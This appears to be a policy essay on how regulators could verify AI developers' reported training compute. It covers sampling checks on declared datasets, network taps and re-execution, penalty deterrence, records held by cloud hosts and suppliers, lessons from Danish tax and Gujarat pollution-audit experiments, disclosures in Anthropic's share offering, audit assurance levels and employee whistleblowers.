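For example, a provider that trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP might omit a sixth of the data from its declared dataset so that the run appears to have used only 10^26 FLOP. Here α = 1.2, and 26 checks would have a 99% chance of detecting the omission. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only whether a run stayed below a compute threshold would cost $15,000–25,000.

These checks work only on a cluster that the collector is monitoring. They wouldn't detect a training run elsewhere, or an earlier run that produced the declared starting weights. Most of the design is untested.

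| Part of the proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Exact training on eight GPUs | Measured: 1.6–8.2% slower |
| Total slowdown for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | Estimate: about 2–10% |
| Proof of one full training step | Estimate: 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, costing about $14,000 |
| Proof of a language model's backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic | Not demonstrated; the first goal is a model with 1 million parameters |
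| Open, formally verified device that hashes traffic at full network speed | Open problem |
| Mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres | Not covered by the basic design |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the backward pass their riskiest milestone, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the whole method. They list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype within about three years.

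Their cost estimate also assumes that the chip adds products one at a time and rounds each result to the nearest value. According to Cankaya, the A100's matrix circuits instead add eight products at once and cut off the extra digits. The proof would have to copy the exact behaviour of each type of chip, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge is another open problem.

Proofs could plausibly require much less computation than earlier estimates suggested, since checking a sample takes far less work than proving everything. But the gap between the largest proofs so far and frontier training is too wide for a regulator to rely on a three-year timetable.

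### Capturing evidence at the network

In Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, network taps hash a cluster's traffic, and a random sample of it is later checked in a secure room inside the data centre. The online version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, explains how two rival states could re-run the sampled work when neither trusts the other's chips.

Each state would bring its own equipment into the room and compare its results with the other's. A small, simple device would send the inputs to a fast AI server but withhold the output the provider had declared. Even if someone had tampered with the server, it could produce a matching result only by doing the calculation. Optical splitters would copy every signal leaving the room, so the data centre's owner could check that no secrets were escaping.

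This works best for inference. A group of a few hundred chips can hold a whole model, so the taps need to record little more than prompts, answers and files entering or leaving. Training servers exchange far more data, so the monitored area might have to cover the entire cluster, or the taps could sample network links at random. Cankaya expects larger clusters to make training across several data centres unnecessary, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues observe that frontier training increasingly spans several sites.

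Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. If zero-knowledge proofs become practical, they could replace the secure room. He calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day to a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof succeeded, the collector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's declared requests were false. Extrapolating from smaller models, he assumes that each proof for a model 100 times as large would take ten times as much computation.

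One commenter objected that exact replay is much harder than the draft suggests, because every part of the software has to give repeatable results and any update could break this. The commenter also thought the cost would push serious work onto unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions, as his own tests had shown. He added that DeepSeek's V4 gives the same results at any batch size.

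The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it and checking a sample with little compute seemed impossible. Saved checkpoints partly solve this problem because a collector can start from any of them, but the provider has to store a huge amount of data. Cankaya himself suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready.

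The commenter's objection about false alarms was harder to dismiss. Cankaya's draft proposes that AI inspectors judge what some jobs were for, and the commenter warned that a cheater could hide among the inspectors' mistakes until people stopped taking alarms seriously. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch could come from either fraud or a fault, and leaves the two sides to negotiate how to investigate it. False alarms should be less of a problem for a collector that only wants compute totals, because it doesn't have to judge the purpose of each job.

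Another commenter thought recording evidence of every forward pass was too ambitious for now. They preferred to start with the telemetry that cloud companies already collect and use it to decide which sites to inspect. A domestic regulator could probably adopt that approach much sooner, but it would have to trust the companies' readings.

Two pilots could show how well re-execution works in practice. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a project by Amodo, an engineering firm, that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's account doesn't give results for either project.

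## Audits, outside records and penalties

A provider may under-report even when the collector is likely to notice, as long as the penalty is small. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in 1968. If a false report brings the provider a gain G, the collector detects it with probability p, and the penalty is F, honesty pays when

p × F > G.

Suppose a false report would save a provider $20 million and the collector has a 10% chance of detecting it. The penalty would then have to exceed $200 million to deter the provider. If the chance of detection were 50%, a penalty over $40 million would be enough.

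This version assumes that the provider keeps its gain after the collector detects a false report. If the collector can also take the gain away, honest reporting is the better choice when p × (F + G) > G, and the $200 million in the example falls to $180 million. Saved money is fairly easy to take back, but a provider that released a model three months early will keep many of the customers it won in that time.

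### What the fines can deter

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Even if detection were certain, a single penalty would deter only violations worth less than $1 million to the developer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

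A developer that wrongly treated itself as exempt could face several penalties, because it would probably also have failed to publish its safety framework and file its quarterly risk summaries. Even ten maximum penalties would total only $10 million. The law doesn't require a compute figure, so a low figure isn't in itself a violation, and the state would first have to prove that the training run crossed the threshold. New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

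The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information, so a false compute figure can itself be an offence. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, which would limit a fine in 2026 to about $138 million. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, so the limit for 2027 will be about $1 billion before the fourth quarter is included.

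| Gain from under-reporting | Detection probability needed with a $1 million penalty | Detection probability needed with a $1 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000, a small saving on compliance | Over 50% | Over 0.05% |
| $20 million, a large saving on compliance | No probability is enough | Over 2% |
| $1.7 billion, a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | No probability is enough | No probability is enough |

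The gains in the table are illustrative. California's law mostly requires paperwork, so a company that evades it probably saves millions of dollars at most. The $1.7 billion in the last row is closer to what a provider might gain by evading a rule that delayed its next model. A $1 billion fine would deter that provider from under-reporting if the regulator could also take back the gain and the probability of detection were above 63%. Tightening a compute rule without raising the penalty makes cheating more attractive.

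### What the formula leaves out

A scandal can cost a company's shareholders far more than a fine. Press reports before Anthropic's share offering valued the company at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, so a 1% fall in its value would cost shareholders at least $15 billion. However, investors may not object to everything that a regulator would. They would punish a company for inventing revenue, but might ignore a training run left out of a government form.

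Unlike a fine paid out of company revenue, personal liability penalizes executives themselves, and the penalty can include prison. Executives and directors who sign a US share-offering document can be personally liable for material misstatements in it. Since 2002, US law has also required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports. A similar certificate for compute totals would cost almost nothing and make it harder for senior managers to claim later that they didn't know how many chips the company was running.

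States are the hardest to penalize. Nobody can make a powerful state pay a fine, so the penalty for breaking a treaty would have to be something like sanctions, the loss of chip supplies, or the other side abandoning the limits too. These measures also hurt whoever imposes them, which a state will consider when deciding whether to cheat. If a hidden training run gives the state a lasting military advantage, detecting it a year later may not help.

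### Records that others hold

Since penalties are often too low and hard to raise, deterrence depends heavily on p, the probability that an omission is detected. Each outside record gives the collector another chance to notice one. Suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of finding an omission, a comparison with the host's records has a 50% chance, and an employee has a 10% chance of reporting it. If these chances are independent, p is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 64%. Without the host's records, p is 28%.

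| Who holds the record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Chips rented, for how long, and basic data on how the customer used them | Other hosts and the provider's own data centres |
| Chip seller | Type, number and delivery date of chips | Whether anyone used or resold them |
| Electricity supplier | The most work a site could have done | The purpose of the work, and power from on-site generators |
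| Cloud marketplace | Requests sold through it | Direct sales |
| Customer | Its own usage | Everyone else's usage |

Hosts hold the most useful records for training compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use hosts much as they already use banks, which must identify their customers and help stop illicit money. Hosts would secure their data centres, keep records, verify customers' claims, and in some cases cut off customers that break the rules.

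A host has at least billing information and basic technical data about its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to recognise large-scale training and work out how much compute it used, without looking at the customer's code. A host couldn't tell which data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, but a collector doesn't need to know either to check a compute total.

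Heim and colleagues based their case study on a 2023 US executive order that would have required hosts to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. They wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers and warned that it needed international support. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### When the host and the developer are connected

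Host records are much weaker evidence when the host and the developer are the same company, as when Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover compute that a company supplies to itself, so that it can't avoid them by classing its use as internal. This would create a duty to report, but the same executives would control both the developer's and the host's figures. A collector would have to get independent evidence from electricity suppliers and chipmakers.

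Partnerships fall somewhere in between. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. An investor might help Anthropic hide a training run, but a competitor would like to see it fined. A supplier also needs accurate bills, so if it left a large rental out of its report to the collector, the report would contradict its own accounts. Collusion is possible but riskier than it would be inside one company.

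Other companies' filings have already revealed some of Anthropic's compute. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX's share-offering document disclosed a contract under which Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029. That document appeared months before Anthropic's filing became public. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the newsletter writer capefearadvisors also cites a July filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf that records a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky.

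A collector could turn that into an upper limit on compute. If each H100 needed about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site could run roughly 290,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The actual chips will be newer and more efficient, so the collector would still need to know which ones the site contained.

Such discoveries depend on what the other company must disclose to its investors. According to capefearadvisors, a deal reportedly worth $6.8 billion between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A collector would need hosts to report every large rental, whether or not it matters to investors.

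For API usage, a few big customers could provide much of the evidence. Financial Express reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, more than 1,900 at least $1 million, and more than 11,900 at least $100,000. These customers together must have spent over $5 billion, or about 15% of Anthropic's revenue for the year, and their actual share is probably much higher. A collector that asked only the largest 250 for their usage receipts would need to make very few requests.

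Customers who break a provider's terms of service are unlikely to show their receipts to a regulator, so the provider could leave out their usage with little risk that they would complain. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from such customers. They probably include rival AI developers training their models on Claude's answers.

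### What Danish tax returns show

The best evidence on outside records comes from income tax. In 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues published the results of an experiment they ran with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited the 2006 tax returns of a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both groups, warning some that it would certainly audit them and others that there was a 50% chance it would.

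Employers, banks and others had already reported roughly 95% of all income to the authority. People failed to report only about 0.3% of this income, compared with roughly 40% of the income that nobody else had reported. The audits and letters led people to declare more of this self-reported income the next year but had no effect on income with an outside record, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

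Self-employed people evaded far more tax than employees, but they too declared nearly all the income that others had reported to the tax authority. This suggests that they evaded more mainly because they had more opportunity, not because employees were more honest. The auditors can't have found every undeclared cash payment, so the true gap between the two groups was probably wider.

A provider that rents its chips is like an employee whose employer reports the salary, because the host can report how much compute the provider used, while one that trains in its own data centre has no host and is more like a self-employed builder. The result is therefore a good reason to collect reports from hosts and compare each with the provider's own figure, as the Danish authority does by computer with income.

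The 0.3% figure is less useful as a forecast. A Danish employer has a reason to report wages in full because it can deduct them from its taxable profit, while a host gains nothing by reporting a customer's chip-hours unless the law requires it. It's also easier for a provider to collude with three or four hosts than for millions of taxpayers to collude with their employers and banks.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

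A collector that can't check everything itself may leave the work to private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law made many polluting factories hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year experiment that tested the effect of ending both practices.

The experiment covered 473 factories. For a random half of them, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent a second team to repeat some measurements and, in the second year, paid the auditors more for accurate readings. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors.

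Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

A collector should expect a provider whose training run slightly exceeds a compute threshold to report a figure just below it. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, but the developers will hire the auditors, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Paying the auditors from a common fund would be an easy improvement, since only a few companies would have to contribute.

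Other parts of the reform are harder to copy. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later, but it can repeat a compute audit only if the provider could not alter the logs after the first visit. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of qualified auditors, which the AI industry doesn't have yet. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

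More inspections alone may not achieve much. In an experiment in Gujarat, which the same researchers published in 2018, the regulator doubled its inspections of some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, partly because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. This is a reason for a collector to use host and electricity records to decide which data centres to visit, while keeping some visits random so that providers can't predict them.

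### What Anthropic's share offering reveals

Companies that sell shares to the public already submit figures that an outside accountant has checked. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October, is a good test of how much such figures can reveal about compute. That filing and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, both contain a warning that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. A collector therefore can't treat SEC review as verification.

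The filing gives total spending on compute and the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware used these to estimate that customers accounted for at most 27% of the spending in the first half of 2026. By the same method, the share was at most 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware calculated its figure for training, research and internal use by subtracting serving costs and an estimated maximum for free access to Claude from the total.

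SEC rules require an audit of a company's annual accounts but not of its figures for part of a year, so the 2026 figures that have attracted most attention fall outside the required audit. For 2025, the auditor had to check that the accounts were free of errors large enough to mislead investors. The auditor didn't have to count operations or establish which training run used which chips.

Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource and doesn't explain how it divides the cost between training, research and serving customers. The method matters to investors because moving costs from serving customers to research makes each sale look more profitable. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of its capacity comes from each type of chip or how much electricity the chips use.

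A provider that wants to under-report training has the opposite incentive, to describe training as customer use. The share offering makes that harder. If a company told investors that customers accounted for 27% of its compute spending but told a collector that customers used 60% of its chip-hours, it would have to explain the difference. Some difference is legitimate, because a company may serve customers on cheaper chips, but a gap that large would deserve an investigation.

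### Why dollars don't convert into FLOP

Anthropic's compute spending rose to $9.86 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined, according to the investment research site Sacra. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion went on short-term compute. Anthropic acknowledges that such compute usually costs more per unit, so its computation may have grown less than its spending.

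If the short-term capacity consisted entirely of H100s, $5 billion would buy 2.5 billion chip-hours at $2 an hour, but only 1.25 billion at $4. Utilisation could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The same spending could therefore buy between 8.9 × 10^26 and 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP, a sixfold range.

The real uncertainty is greater, because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which differ in price and speed. It also records the expense when capacity becomes available, whether or not it uses the chips. Its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments even if the capacity is idle, so a large bill doesn't prove that Anthropic did a lot of computation.

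Small errors in the accounts can also matter for a compute threshold. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026. One percent of that is $188 million, which investors might reasonably ignore. At $2 an hour, it would pay for 94 million H100-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. An error that few financial auditors would consider important could therefore hide a training run above the threshold in the American state laws.

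Financial records can still help detect larger discrepancies. They give the collector a rough upper limit on how much compute a provider could have rented, and they are hard to falsify because the other party to each transaction has its own copy. To calculate a reliable compute total from them, the collector would need each invoice to list the chip type and number of hours, which hosts already know.

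### How far auditors can see

Few AI audits give auditors nearly as much access as financial auditors have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.

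An AAL-2 audit covers the whole company, and the auditor sees more internal records and relies less on the company's statements than at AAL-1. The paper that proposes these levels recommends that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-4, the auditor would monitor the company continuously and could rule out significant deception. According to the paper, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

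This is a serious limitation for compute reporting, where the problem is deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor might find an honest arithmetic mistake in a compute total but would probably miss a cluster the company never mentioned. AAL-2 is more promising because Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the records auditors should see. An AAL-2 auditor who also had the host's invoices could probably tell that a large rental had been left out, even if the company had tried to hide it.

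Brundage and colleagues' proposals on independence address much of what went wrong in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, work under standard terms that stop the company from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain business if audits became standard, but that doesn't make the paper's criticism of current practice wrong.

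### Who decides what an auditor may publish

An independent audit is of little use to the public if the company can suppress the findings. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside assessors usually work under private contracts, and that developers have considerable influence over what the assessors examine and whether and when they publish.

In August 2025, the research organisation METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had required the right to approve its report. METR said this wasn't true of its other published reports. There is no sign that OpenAI changed the conclusions, but readers can't tell what a company would have blocked. Contracts can also conceal who is paying. Epoch AI's agreement prevented it from disclosing until late 2024 that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark.

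Lawmakers could avoid part of this dispute for compute reports, because the collector needs the audit results more than the public does. They could let companies object to publication but still require auditors to send their full findings to the collector. US securities law already has a similar rule. If a listed company's auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company neither corrects it nor reports it to the SEC, the auditor must report it.

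Companies have made some voluntary concessions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, understands from the share-offering document that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company even if its competitors don't, but would take other measures to slow AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Embedded evaluators could notice an undeclared cluster that a visiting auditor would miss. How much they can report to a government will depend on their contracts, which a company can renegotiate, unlike a law.

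### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A log detailed enough to check a compute total would list every experiment and its size. A competitor could use it to work out which ideas had failed and which had done well enough to scale up. That information is worth far more than the total. Spies would also want the log, and each extra copy gives them another chance to steal it.

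The risk grows because few auditors are qualified. One firm might inspect three rival developers in the same year, and its staff could later take jobs with any of them. Even careful staff would still remember what they had read about the other two.

These arguments justify strict limits on where auditors read the records and what they take away, but they are much weaker arguments against having auditors at all. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a small part of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board, and in some cases the regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. Companies already share secrets on similar terms with financial auditors and potential buyers.

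Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its share-offering document in June, about four months before the public version, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. A compute total could stay confidential permanently, and whoever collects it could publish only whether it was above the threshold.

### Employees as witnesses

Employees can expose an omission that leaves no trace in the records an auditor receives. A developer can hide a large training run only if everyone who knows about it stays silent, which is less likely the more people know. If 200 people know and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With five people, it is about 2.5%. The 0.5% figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, although colleagues influence one another.

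People are more likely to report false compute figures when the law protects them. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, so an engineer who reports a false figure doesn't need to hold a safety role to be protected, though California's law may require one. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million, but this applies to false compute figures only if the company has misled its investors.

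A reward on the same scale would be a weak incentive under California's law. Even 30% of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, and many AI engineers could lose several times that if a scandal reduced the value of their shares. With a $1 billion fine, the reward would be at least $100 million.

Automation may leave fewer potential witnesses to a hidden training run. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and Claude made more than 90% of that month's contributions to its code, according to Financial Express. If AI agents eventually launch and manage most training jobs as well, a provider could hide a run with the help of far fewer people, and the collector would have to rely more on evidence from hosts, electricity suppliers and the chips.
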